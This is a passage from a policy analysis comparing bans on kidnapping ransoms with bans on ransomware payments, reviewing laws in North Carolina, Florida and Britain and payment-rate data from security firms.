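The government later tried putting pressure on companies. In 2011, kidnappers seized 23 employees of the Canadian firm Talisman Energy, and reports spread of a ransom deal worth about $2.6 million. The government then threatened to stop multinationals that paid ransoms from doing business in the country. That threat is easier to enforce than a ban on payments by parents, because companies need official permission to operate and have accounts the government can inspect. But Lesmes and Liska note that when governments forbid payment, some people pay anyway, stop reporting it and turn to private negotiators, so the authorities know less about the crime.

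Nigeria's Senate voted in April 2022 for a minimum sentence of 15 years in prison for anyone who pays a ransom, and the death penalty for kidnappers whose hostages die. Mass abductions continued, and in March 2024 gunmen took more than 130 pupils from a school in Kuriga, in the north-west. A parent who risks 15 years in prison has a strong reason to hide a payment even after the child is home, when the police could most use the information. Italy avoids this problem by exempting relatives.

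The Senate's penalties for kidnappers have a sounder basis. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, found that hostages died more often after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, because killing a hostage then added less to the sentence. The trend reversed once Italy also raised the penalty for murder. Reserving the death penalty for kidnappings in which the hostage dies gives kidnappers a reason to keep hostages alive.

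### Governments that refused to bargain

Around 1970, urban guerrillas kidnapped diplomats and executives in Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina. Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss ambassador. Uruguay refused to release 150 prisoners, so the guerrillas killed an American adviser, and they later kidnapped the British ambassador. Argentina's government also refused the kidnappers' demands, but companies there paid ransoms.

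Argentina is the clearest case of kidnappers shifting to other targets. The guerrillas switched from kidnapping officials to kidnapping company executives, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. They chose executives deliberately, which was possible because an executive's employer is easy to identify.

By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in all three countries. RAND researchers concluded in 1975 that the main cause was the governments' destruction of the kidnapping groups through mass arrests and torture. Jenkins found that law enforcement also limited kidnapping in the United States, where families routinely pay ransoms, often with help from the Federal Bureau of Investigation. Ordinary kidnapping for ransom has stayed uncommon there because kidnappers are very likely to end up in prison.

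The American no-concessions policy dates from 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September held diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon said publicly that the government would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the gunmen killed two Americans and a Belgian. The policy applies only to the government's dealings with terrorists. Other governments have freed prisoners to get American hostages back, and families may pay, though this was not always clear to them. According to *Four Myths About Ransoms*, an official reportedly told relatives of James Foley, whom the Islamic State group (ISIS) beheaded in 2014, that they would be prosecuted if they paid. President Obama confirmed in 2015 that families who paid would not be prosecuted.

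Jenkins gives three reasons why kidnappers might ignore the policy. They may not know about it. They may not believe it, given that the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. Or they may not care, because they want publicity, or money from a family or an employer. He thinks the third reason matters most. Kidnappers took 356 Americans between 1970 and 2016, according to the Global Terrorism Database, and 118 of the kidnappings were by unknown groups, most of them apparently criminals who wanted cash from whoever would pay.

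### Whether concessions lead to more kidnappings

In 2012 a senior American Treasury official said that kidnappers seemed to avoid American and British hostages because they knew no ransom would follow. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested this by comparing kidnappings of citizens from three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay. They used a model in which the average rate of kidnapping can jump at certain dates, estimated those dates from the data, and measured how much kidnappers' past success in winning concessions raised the number of later kidnappings.

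Jenkins reports how often kidnappers won a concession:

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Other European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers of Americans won concessions slightly more often than kidnappers of people from the countries that reportedly pay, so kidnappers could learn very little from the no-concessions label. After 2001, kidnappers were about twice as likely to win concessions for a European hostage as for an American.

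Brandt and colleagues estimate that kidnappers' successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, their estimate is 26% to 57%. They conclude that the United States and Britain avoided an 87% rise in the typical rate of kidnappings of their citizens after 2001. An earlier study, cited by Detotto and colleagues, estimated that each concession led to two or three more abductions.

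Other researchers have found no such protection. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), from the Washington research institute New America, covers 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001 by terrorists, militants and pirates. Americans were the largest group, with 225, followed by 148 Italians, 143 French people and 137 Britons. The report attributes kidnapping to instability in countries such as Iraq and Syria, whatever the victim's nationality. Jenkins also cites a 2015 West Point study by Loertscher and Milton, who found no discernible rise in kidnappings of French citizens, although the press often accused France of paying. They thought jihadist groups mostly took hostages opportunistically. In some countries, criminals seize whoever they can and sell the hostages to terrorist groups.

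Brandt and colleagues could reply that the raw counts don't contradict them. They agree that terrorists will go on seizing Americans for publicity and out of grievance, but claim that more Americans would otherwise have been seized. Jenkins calls their findings robust but objects that they depend on kidnappers knowing a victim's nationality beforehand. Some of the Europeans in the data were also easier for al-Qaeda to reach, because its kidnappers worked in former French North Africa.

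Neither side has a count of how many people of each nationality the kidnappers could have reached. If a region has 1,000 American residents and 100 French ones, and kidnappers take ten of each, the totals are equal but the French face ten times the risk. Americans travel and work in so many places that they could be the largest group of hostages even if kidnappers preferred other nationalities. The missing count also weakens the estimates of Brandt and colleagues. If a group grows stronger in an area full of Europeans, it will take more of them and win more ransoms, and the ransoms may seem to have caused the later kidnappings.

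Both sets of findings could be largely right. Loertscher and Milton allow that ransoms may encourage groups to kidnap more people overall, even if the groups don't pick victims by nationality. In that case, a French payment would endanger Americans too, and an American refusal would protect French travellers about as much as American ones, much as hidden transmitters in some cars also protect cars without them. Concessions would then lead to more kidnappings, as Brandt and colleagues found, but most of the benefit they credit to American and British policy would be shared by everyone at risk.

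### What happened to the hostages

There is stronger evidence that refusing to pay harms current hostages than that it protects anyone else. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. Captors murdered 90 Western hostages between 2001 and 2016, of whom 41 were American and 14 British. ISIS and its predecessors murdered 13 of the 15 Americans they took, while 14 of the 16 continental Europeans held by ISIS in Syria came home.

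Jihadist groups' hatred of the United States must explain part of the difference, since they were at war with it for most of the period, and Britain fought in the same wars. But they also regarded France as an enemy, and French hostages had a much better chance of release. When France took a harder line in 2010, paying fewer ransoms and attempting more rescues, hostage deaths increased. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's records came after the change, some during rescue attempts or in revenge for them.

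Applied to a round number, the estimate of Brandt and colleagues implies that kidnappers take 100 Americans under a policy of refusal and 187 under a policy of concessions. If 25% of the 100 are freed, 75 die or stay in captivity. With concessions, that number would be the same if 60% of the 187 were freed, and about 36 at the European rate of 81%. Unless hostility to Americans accounts for more than a third of the gap between the American and European release rates, refusal leaves more Americans dead or captive, even if it prevents as many kidnappings as its supporters estimate. This rough calculation leaves out any protection for other countries' citizens. It also leaves out the people whom terrorists kill with weapons bought with ransom money, which is now one of the main arguments for refusal.

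### What carries over to digital extortion

Catching kidnappers did more to reduce kidnapping than refusing to pay them, but it is also the hardest measure to apply to digital extortion. Sicilian Mafia bosses forbade kidnapping in the early 1970s because it attracted the police, according to Tommaso Buscetta, who was one of them. An extorter who sends threats from abroad attracts far less police attention at home. Lesmes and Liska point out that the Russian government has been reluctant to arrest ransomware gangs, which puts those gangs in a position closer to that of the Colombian guerrillas than to that of an American kidnapper.

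Italy's asset freeze would be nearly useless against small demands. It depended on the police hearing about the crime, and on ransoms so large that families had to draw on property or bank accounts. Someone who receives a fake sexual image of themselves and a demand for $800 can pay the same evening without telling anyone. A ban would probably work better on large organisations, because they keep accounts and need staff, banks or lawyers to approve a big payment.

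A ban on digital ransoms could lead to a change like the move to express kidnappings. Extorters may ask for less and set shorter deadlines, so that victims pay before a regulator or lawyer gets involved. Software that can run thousands of small negotiations at once would make this easier for them than it was for Sardinian kidnappers, who had to hold somebody captive.

A reputation for refusing to pay should also give less protection against online extortion than against kidnapping. Terrorist kidnappers seem to have taken whoever was within reach, even though hostages were expensive to hold, and people who can send threats cheaply have even less reason to be selective.

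Refusing to pay usually does less harm to the victim in digital extortion than in kidnapping, because there is no hostage to kill. Lesmes and Liska argue that governments can therefore experiment with ransomware policy at less risk. This argument is fair for most companies but weaker for hospitals, where patients' treatment can depend on the locked systems.

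## Laws that ban or restrict ransomware payments

North Carolina and Florida have banned public bodies from making ransomware payments. Britain plans a ban that would also cover private operators of critical infrastructure. Other governments have not banned all payments, but require victims to report them or forbid payments to particular criminals.

### What each law forbids

North Carolina's ban became law in November 2021. The General Assembly's *State entities and ransomware payments* (2021) bars state agencies, cities, counties, public schools, community colleges and the state university from paying or communicating with an attacker who has encrypted their data and offers to decrypt it for a ransom. They must also consult the state's Department of Information Technology. The law names no penalty and no exemption. Because it refers only to encrypted data, it doesn't cover a thief who copies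 a school's files and threatens to publish them, which is an obvious alternative for attackers.

Florida's ban is a single sentence in the Florida Senate's *Ransomware incident compliance* (2023), which says a state agency, county or municipality "may not pay or otherwise comply with a ransom demand". Again, the ban states no penalty or exemption. It took effect on 1 July 2022, along with a duty to report attacks within 12 hours, according to the law firm Hunton's *Florida Enacts Law Prohibiting State Agencies from Paying Cyber Ransoms*. *Florida Follows North Carolina in Prohibiting State Agencies from Paying Ransoms*, an analysis on the legal news site Mondaq, notes that Florida seems to leave out school districts and universities. The ban also lets officials talk to attackers, which can help them learn how bad the attack is or delay the publication of stolen data.

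The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) committed the British government to developing its ban. On 3 December 2026, the Cabinet Office said that the measures would go into the forthcoming National Security Bill, but it gave no start date, penalties or exemptions. In the earlier consultation, 44% of respondents thought civil penalties were appropriate and 31% thought criminal ones were, while 43% wanted exceptions to the ban and 40% did not.

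The government also seems to have dropped the part of its 2025 plan that would have made victims outside the ban give notice before paying. Officials could then have blocked payments to sanctioned criminals or terrorists, though they would not have formally approved other payments. Martin reported that neither the announcement nor the accompanying statement to Parliament mentioned this scheme. Medium and large organisations will instead disclose payments afterwards, so officials will lose the chance to talk them out of paying.

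*Ransomware*, a review of the rules in 2022 by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, describes an American bill that would have stopped financial institutions from making ransom payments over $100,000 unless a federal law enforcement agency authorised them. Attackers could avoid such a threshold by asking for $99,000. Several respondents to the British consultation feared that thresholds would push criminals towards smaller demands and more frequent attacks.

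Australia and New York require some businesses to report ransom payments. Since May 2025, Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 has required businesses with a turnover above A$3 million to report a payment within 72 hours. Since December 2023, New York's financial regulator has required the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses to report a payment within 24 hours and to explain within 30 days why they paid and what alternatives they considered. Neither rule bans payment, but both produce records that researchers could use.

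Sanctions laws forbid payments to certain criminals, whoever the victim is. An article in the legal publication Lawfare cites the US Treasury's October 2020 advisory on the sanctions risks of ransomware payments as evidence that some payments were already illegal. A victim can face a civil fine even without knowing that the attacker was on the sanctions list. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, but its first known investigation of a suspected breach of cyber sanctions came to light only in 2026. Victims often don't know who is attacking them, and a sanctioned gang can work under a new name. These laws probably make victims and their banks more cautious without cutting off any one gang for long.

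| Rule | Who it covers | What it forbids or requires | Penalty and exemptions | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | State and local public bodies, including schools | No payment to, or contact with, attackers who encrypt data | None stated | November 2021 |
| Florida | State agencies, counties, municipalities | No payment or other compliance with a ransom demand | None stated | July 2022 |
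| Britain (plan) | Public bodies and critical infrastructure | No ransomware payments | Not announced | Not announced |
| Australia | Businesses with turnover above A$3 million, and critical infrastructure | Report a payment within 72 hours | Civil penalty; smaller businesses exempt | May 2025 |
| New York financial rules | Firms that the state's financial regulator licenses | Report a payment within 24 hours, explain it within 30 days | The regulator's usual penalties | December 2023 |
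| American sanctions | Anyone under American jurisdiction | No payment to sanctioned people or groups | Civil fines; the Treasury rarely licenses a payment | Treasury advisory October 2020 |
| Counter Ransomware Initiative statement | Institutions under the governments that joined | No ransomware payments | Not binding | 2023 |

### What happened in North Carolina and Florida

Nobody seems to have published a statistical evaluation of either state's ban, and the public counts are too sparse to replace one. Local governments, community colleges and schools in North Carolina reported 17 ransomware attacks between 2016 and 2019 and another 17 in 2020, according to the North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *NC's Whole of State Approach to Cybersecurity* (2021). The state began requiring local governments to report cyber incidents in 2019, so some of that rise may be due to better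 reporting.

The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *Collective Defense and Support* (2022) counts 29 significant incidents in 2021, 18 of them reported by local bodies, but these include attacks other than ransomware, such as denial-of-service attacks on telephone systems. The state doesn't seem to have released a count of ransomware attacks on public bodies for any year since the ban.

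North Carolina publishes the number of data breach notices that involve ransomware, from all sectors. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *2025 Data Breach Report* charts 356 in 2020, 857 in 2022 and 1,298 in 2025. (The text gives 570 for 2025, which is also its figure for email breaches and looks like a slip.) WRAL's *Ransomware attacks surge in NC, hacker negotiator shares perspective* (2026) gives 843 for 2023 and 1,215 for 2024. These figures could be used to argue for or against the ban, because they were nearly flat from 2022 to 2023 but have risen overall since 2020.

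Most of the notices come from organisations the ban doesn't cover, so neither reading is sound. Any organisation that loses North Carolinians' personal data must file a notice, wherever it is based. Of the 2,349 breach notices of all kinds filed in 2025, government bodies filed 90 and educational institutions filed 155.

Florida's evidence comes from news reports. Cyber Florida's *Florida Ransomware Incidents 2020-2024* lists 30 attacks across all sectors, compared with 18 from 2016 to 2019, a rise from 4.5 to 6 a year. The ban took effect midway through the later period, so the comparison can't show what it did. The University of South Florida, which worked on the earlier count, reported that 14 of the 18 attacks hit municipalities, counties and other public services, and that 11 of those 14 took place in 2019. Almost any later year would therefore look like an improvement on 2019.

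The co-chairs of the Ransomware Task Force, a group of experts from industry and government, wrote in *Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments* (Daniel, Davis and colleagues, 2024) that attacks on governments that banned themselves from paying have not clearly decreased. They gave no counts. No one has shown a clear decrease, but that does not mean the bans achieved nothing, because the available data would have missed even a large decrease.

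Suppose that North Carolina's public bodies reported 17 attacks in the year before a ban. A number that small varies by chance from year to year, so the count would have to fall to six the next year before the usual statistical test, which accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, could rule out chance. The test would almost certainly miss the effect of a ban that prevented a third of the attacks.

Displacement would be even harder to detect. If ten attacks a year had moved from public bodies to private organisations, they would have added about 1% to the state's ransomware notices, which rose by 372 between 2023 and 2024. TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* reports a warning from negotiators at Sygnia, a security company, that some attackers may respond to bans with more aggressive or more personal threats. The warning is plausible, but the negotiators gave no figures,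 and they lose work when victims can't pay.

Even if ransomware attacks in North Carolina had clearly fallen by a large amount, it would be hard to credit the ban. The same budget gave the state $7.5 million a year for cybersecurity, and the state had recently extended intrusion detection to 42 counties, school districts and colleges. Better defences would reduce successful attacks whether or not victims could pay. The state's chief information officer expected the ban to deter attackers but told Government Technology, a magazine for public officials, that it was too early to tell.

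### The arguments for a ban, and the replies

Supporters mainly expect a ban to cut criminals' income. For a single state the effect must be tiny, since a gang that can no longer collect from North Carolina's counties can still attack victims elsewhere. Jen Ellis, a co-chair of the task force, said in Government Technology's *Banning Ransomware Payments Brings New Challenges* that standalone state bans were unlikely to have a big impact on ransomware. A national ban covering all victims would cut criminals' income more. Half of the respondents to the British consultation wanted the ban to go further than the government proposed, and half of those wanted it to cover the whole economy.

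Sixty percent of respondents also thought the ban would discourage attacks on the organisations it covers. The figure was 79% among respondents from the public sector and critical infrastructure, and 54% among the others. The 233 people and organisations that responded chose to take part, and their answers reflect what potential victims hope, which may differ from what attackers will do.

A ban might also make attackers believe in advance that a victim will refuse to pay, which an ordinary firm's promise does not do. How strongly a ban commits victims to refusing depends on what happens to those who break it. North Carolina and Florida rely on officials' reluctance to break the law and on the difficulty of hiding a payment from public funds. That may be enough for a county with auditors, but a private power company might find it easier to pay through a foreign parent. Some British respondents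 asked how the ban would apply to firms with headquarters abroad.

Criminals may also doubt that the government will keep to a ban, since the legislature that passed it can make an exception once patients are in danger. Lapan and Sandler found the same weakness in vows never to negotiate over hostages. Daniel and colleagues expect some criminals to test the government by attacking services it can't bear to lose.

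The benefit officials feel most directly from a payment ban is not having to decide whether to pay. In The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments*, Rob Main, North Carolina's chief risk officer, explained that the state's law removes the question of paying, so its response team can get on with recovery. This benefit should hold even if no attacker has heard of the ban. But North Carolina also forbids its officials to talk to attackers, so they lose whatever they might have learned by stalling. Florida's law also spares officials the decision, but it lets them talk to attackers.

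### The arguments against, and the replies

The most serious objection to a ban is that it could harm hospital patients. British authorities have linked one patient's death to the Synnovis attack, which delayed a blood test result, and dozens of other patients came to harm. How much of such harm a ban would cause depends on how much sooner a service recovers if the victim pays. A ban would add a week of delayed tests if payment would have restored a laboratory a week earlier, but little delay if the laboratory had to rebuild its systems anyway. Nobody publishes recovery times that would settle this for hospitals.

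The *Lawfare* article proposes a general ban with exceptions where human life is at risk. Daniel and colleagues object that criminals would concentrate on any publicly exempt category, as Dewan's model would suggest. They add that few victims would apply for case-by-case waivers, because victims want to pay quickly and quietly. If so, such waivers would not make hospitals much more attractive to attackers than a total ban would, but they would also help few patients unless officials could decide within hours.

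Small firms have fewer resources to recover from an attack, and Daniel and colleagues write that many would close if one stopped them trading for long. The British plan leaves most of them free to pay and puts £90 million towards expert help for small and medium-sized businesses. As a result, any attacks the ban displaces may shift to them.

Like the kidnapping bans, a ban on ransomware payments may lead victims to pay in secret, as Daniel and colleagues and some respondents to the British consultation warned. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend's *Enough with the Sticks* (2021) adds that criminals can then extort the victim again by threatening to expose the illegal payment.

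The *Lawfare* proposal includes an outright ban on secret payments, and Britain will pair its ban with compulsory reporting. But an organisation that broke the ban would incriminate itself by filing a report. Governments may enforce bans more effectively by holding banks and cryptocurrency brokers liable, because these firms have less to gain from an illegal payment than a desperate victim does. The Home Office is still working out what liability financial institutions should bear.

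Criminals can also collect from organisations just outside a ban. North Carolina's ban covers its public schools but not PowerSchool, a private company that sells software to public schools in all 100 of the state's counties. After a hacker stole pupils' and teachers' records in December 2024, PowerSchool paid to have them deleted, but the hacker then tried to extort the state's school districts, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice. In the British consultation, 62% of respondents wanted the ban to include suppliers to covered organisations. Some opponents replied that this would come close to banning payments across the economy.

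Some respondents said that if the rules leave out individuals, attackers might threaten an organisation's key people personally instead of attacking its systems. This gap matters more as fake images get cheaper to make. Neither state's ban, nor the British plan as announced, would stop a hospital director from using their own money to suppress a faked sexual picture, because these measures cover ransomware and such a threat need not involve the organisation's systems.

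### The Ransomware Task Force's conditions

Daniel and colleagues think that banning payments under 2024 conditions would probably make things worse, and that governments would need several years of preparation before they could consider a ban. They list 16 milestones for this preparation. Five concern victims' readiness, including a national standard for ransomware defence, money for those who adopt it, and compulsory basic security for critical infrastructure and local governments. Three concern diplomatic warnings, an international police partnership and joint task forces.

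Three more measures aim to disrupt the criminals by enforcing existing law on cryptocurrency exchanges, regularly seizing the criminals' servers and money, and using insurers' data in investigations. The last five, which prepare for a time when victims no longer pay ransoms, include a fund to help victims recover, an end to tax deductions for ransoms, compulsory reporting of attacks, and a duty to weigh costs and benefits before paying.

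Much of this would reduce payments without a ban, and the co-chairs offer the list as a way either to prepare for a ban or to make one less necessary. They don't say how much progress on each item would be enough, so a government could postpone a ban indefinitely. Of the conditions, the recovery fund affects hospitals and councils most directly, because it lowers the cost of refusing. Britain's announcement mentions no such fund for the public bodies that will lose the option of paying.

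The co-chairs accept that a government could ban payments by public bodies before private ones. They suggest reasons other than deterrence, such as keeping taxpayers' money from criminals and encouraging public bodies to prepare. North Carolina's and Florida's bans are easier to defend on those grounds than as deterrents.

### A study that could separate deterrence from displacement

The two states' laws started eight months apart and cover different bodies, and researchers could use these differences to study the laws' effects. A study would count ransomware attacks each quarter on four groups, starting a few years before North Carolina's ban. The groups would be the bodies each law covers, organisations in the same states that it leaves out, public bodies in neighbouring states without a ban, and, as a control, public bodies in distant states.

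Suppose a state bans its public bodies from paying ransoms, and attacks on them fall from 20 to 15 a year while attacks on similar bodies in distant states rise from 100 to 120. Without the ban, attacks on the covered bodies would probably also have risen by 20%, to 24, so the ban reduced them by nine. If attacks on public bodies in neighboring states rise from 40 to 54, when the general trend would have taken them to 48, six of the nine seem to have moved there. That leaves three attacks deterred, or fewer if attacks on private firms in the state also rose more than the trend explains.

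Displaced attacks could still reach the distant group. Florida offers a better test because its ban covers cities but not schools. If attackers know the rules, attacks on Florida's schools should rise relative to attacks on its cities after July 2022, and no such gap should appear in North Carolina, where the ban covers both. If attacks on schools and cities follow the same trend in both states, attackers probably aren't paying attention to the law.

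The study would also need records of each state's security spending and counts of data thefts in which the attackers encrypt nothing, because North Carolina's law does not cover those thefts. At 17 attacks a year, one state would supply enough data to detect a fall of about a third, given four years of counts before the ban and four after. Detecting a smaller fall would require data from more places with bans.

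Reporting is the harder requirement. North Carolina and Florida both make public bodies report incidents, and Florida law requires the state's Cybersecurity Operations Center to send legislative leaders a consolidated report every quarter. Those reports could be used in a comparison, but it would also need equally complete reports, under the same definition, from private organisations and from states with no ban. If a ban itself leads more victims to report, as North Carolina's duty to consult the state might, researchers should leave out the first few months or check the reports against recovery firms' records.

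Britain could design a better study than either state. It could, for example, apply the ban to councils a year before schools, though attackers might rush to hit schools while they could still pay. The decision not to publish a list of covered infrastructure allows another comparison, because attackers can recognise a hospital or a council but may not know whether a particular private operator is allowed to pay. If this knowledge affects whom they attack, attacks on hospitals and councils should decline more than attacks on covered private operators.

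None of this will work unless the reporting duty starts before the ban. A year or two of compulsory reports would give Britain the baseline that the Home Office admits it lacks. The government has put both measures in the same bill and has not said which will take effect first.

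## Ransomware since 2019: fewer victims pay, more are attacked

The longest record of who pays comes from Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware attackers for their victims. In the first quarter of 2019, 85% of its cases ended in a payment, according to Coveware's *Improved Security and Backups Result in Record Low Number of Ransomware Payments* (2023). That quarter was unusually high, and the rate for the whole year was 76%. By 2022 it had fallen to 41%. Veeam, which sells backup software, has since bought the company. Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) puts the rate for the second quarter of 2026 at 19%, the lowest so far. The rate rose to just over 20% in the third quarter, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

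Meanwhile, ransomware groups are naming more victims on their leak sites than ever. The security company Check Point counted 2,830 in the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*), above its previous record of 2,416 in the last quarter of 2025 (Check Point Research, 2026, *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026*). For the same quarter of 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) gives 2,760, and *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) gives 2,627. These counts all rely on criminals' claims, so their agreement is better evidence of the number of posts than of the number of attacks. The lists can also grow because more victims refuse to pay, as a speaker in SANS Institute's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less?* pointed out.

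Taken at face value, the figures suggest that victims have cut the criminals' success rate by three-quarters without deterring them, but whether that is right depends on what each data series counts and how the criminals' income changed.

### Why the payment rates differ

Estimates of the payment rate for roughly the same period range from 19% to 54%. Much of the gap comes from which victims each estimate counts.

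Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) covers 2,158 organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees in 17 countries, all hit by ransomware in the previous year. Attackers encrypted files in 56% of attacks, and 48% of the victims whose files were encrypted paid. If few of the others paid, about 27% of all victims did. The same calculation gives 35% for the 2023 survey, 39% for 2024 and 25% for 2025. Most of the drop between 2024 and 2025 came from firms stopping attacks before encryption, rather than from victims with encrypted files refusing to pay.

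Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes a yearly study of data breaches. In its 2025 edition, 64% of ransomware victims did not pay, up from 50% two years earlier, The Record reported. The 2026 figure was nearly 70%, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). That implies just over 30% paid, close to the adjusted Sophos figure.

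Coveware's rate is lower partly because many of its clients are victims of data theft alone, who pay less often than victims with locked files. The company also advises clients to start by assuming they won't pay, so its rate partly reflects how well they follow that advice. Organisations without an adviser may behave differently. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) reports a survey by the security company Proofpoint, which found that 54% of victims worldwide pay.

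GuidePoint, another security company, negotiates for clients mostly in severe cases. The share of these clients who paid fell from 50% in the third quarter of 2025 to just under 21% a year later. But that is a change from about nine payments in 18 cases to six in 29, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20.

| Data from | Victims counted | Earlier payment rate | Latest payment rate |
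|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Its own clients, including victims of data theft alone | 76% (2019) | 19% (second quarter of 2026) |
| GuidePoint | Its clients in ransom negotiations | 50% (third quarter of 2025) | 21% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Verizon | Ransomware victims in its breach data | 50% (2023 edition) | About 30% (2026 edition) |
| Sophos | Surveyed firms with encrypted files | 26% (2020) | 48% (2026) |
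| Proofpoint | Surveyed victims | Not available | 54% (2026) |

The Sophos series is the only one in the table that rose, from 26% in 2020 to 56% in 2024, while Coveware's rate fell by more than half. The difference between counting all victims and counting only those with encrypted files can't explain opposite trends. In *Ransomware threat actors pivot from big game to big shame hunting* (2022), Coveware dismissed an unnamed survey that showed more firms paying and cited the steady fall among its own cases. That fall is real, but it may have begun among firms that hire negotiators. Since 2024, every series with more than one reading has fallen.

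### Attacks, payment rate and average payment

Criminals' revenue is the number of attacks multiplied by the share of victims who pay and the average payment. When a smaller share pays, revenue therefore falls only if the number of attacks and the average payment don't rise enough to make up for it.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that ransomware groups received $892 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025. Revenue thus fell by 8% while claimed attacks rose by 50%, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The company's payment rates, as given in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, were 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023 and 28.8% in 2025. For 2024, Computing prints 63.8% and TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* prints 62.8%. With the lower figure, the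 changes from 2024 to 2025 are:

0.92 (revenue) = 1.50 (attacks) × 0.46 (payment rate) × 1.34 (average payment)

The number of payments fell by about 31%, and the average payment must have risen by about a third. Income per claimed attack fell by 39%. The payment rate and the number of payers both fell, which suggests that some victims who would once have paid now refuse. If attackers had merely reached more people who were unlikely to pay, the number of payers would have risen.

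Chainalysis's annual totals need adjusting before they can be compared, because the company keeps finding more payments after each year ends. It collects wallet addresses from sources such as ransom notes and dark-web posts, according to SANS Institute. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, and its first estimate for 2025 was 1% higher. It expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million. The safest reading is that revenue was flat in 2025, after a large fall from the record $1.25 billion of 2023.

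The payment rate is less certain because Chainalysis gives no formula for it. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) attributes the record low to steady payments and more claimed attacks, so the company probably compares the payments it traces with leak-site posts. If it divides payments by posts, the calculation above holds. If it divides payments by the sum of posts and payers, assuming that gangs don't list victims who pay, then the number of payments fell by 64% and the average payment rose to more than two and a half times its 2024 level. The median payment rose nearly fivefold, from $12,738 to $59,556, which fits the larger increase better but doesn't prove it.

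The same uncertainty affects the number of attacks. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 organisations and list only those that refuse to pay. At a payment rate of 63% they list 370 names, and at 29% they list 710, so the lists nearly double with no increase in attacks. If Chainalysis's payment rates applied to all victims, the 50% rise in listed victims in 2025 would mean that attacks fell by about a fifth. With Coveware's rates, which averaged 30% in 2024 and 24% in 2025, the same rise would mean that attacks grew by about 38%.

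More refusals can't explain much of the rise in listed victims in 2026, whichever source is right about 2025. GuidePoint counted 75% more listed victims in the third quarter than a year earlier, while Coveware's payment rate fell only from 23% to just over 20%. That drop alone would lengthen the lists by about 3%. The rest of the rise must come from more attacks or from more false and recycled claims.

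Coveware's figures also show why a falling payment rate may not reduce criminals' income. Multiplying each quarter's payment rate by its average payment gives the average income per case, which was about $87,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and $118,000 in the fourth (Coveware, *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet*, 2025; *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, the payment rate reached a record low, but income per case was about $357,000 because a few victims paid very large sums. It then dropped to roughly $210,000. Income per case has varied too much to show a trend, but it has not fallen along with the payment rate.

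Other companies report conflicting trends in the size of payments. GuidePoint's average rose from $240,000 to $321,000, while the median in the Sophos survey fell from $1 million to $769,000. Sophos also found that the median demand had dropped by 65% in two years, to $698,000, which counts against the idea that gangs are raising their demands to suit the few victims who will pay most. Verizon's median for 2026 was $139,875. It gave the previous year's median as $150,000, but its 2025 edition had given $115,000. The median either fell slightly or rose by about a fifth, depending on which earlier figure is right.

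### The Clop campaigns

The criminal group Clop has run much the same operation at least six times since 2021, while its victims became far less willing to pay. Each time, it obtained a way to exploit an unknown flaw in widely used business software, copied data from as many of the software's users as it could, and demanded money from each, without encrypting anything.

Coveware estimated the payment rate in the early campaigns from the cases it handled. The last column shows Coveware's payment rates multiplied by its counts of affected organisations.

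| Software | Year | Organisations affected | Estimated payment rate | Number of payers this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100–150 | About 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo | 2024 | Several hundred | No payments recorded | None recorded |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | 2025 | Hundreds | Very low, no figure given | Unknown |
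| PTC Windchill | 2026 | About 71 named | No payments confirmed | None confirmed |

More organisations probably paid after the MOVEit theft than after the Accellion theft, even though the payment rate was one-tenth as high, because MOVEit reached at least 20 times as many organisations. Coveware's count for MOVEit includes organisations affected only indirectly, some of which may never have received a demand, so the payment rate among those that did may have been higher.

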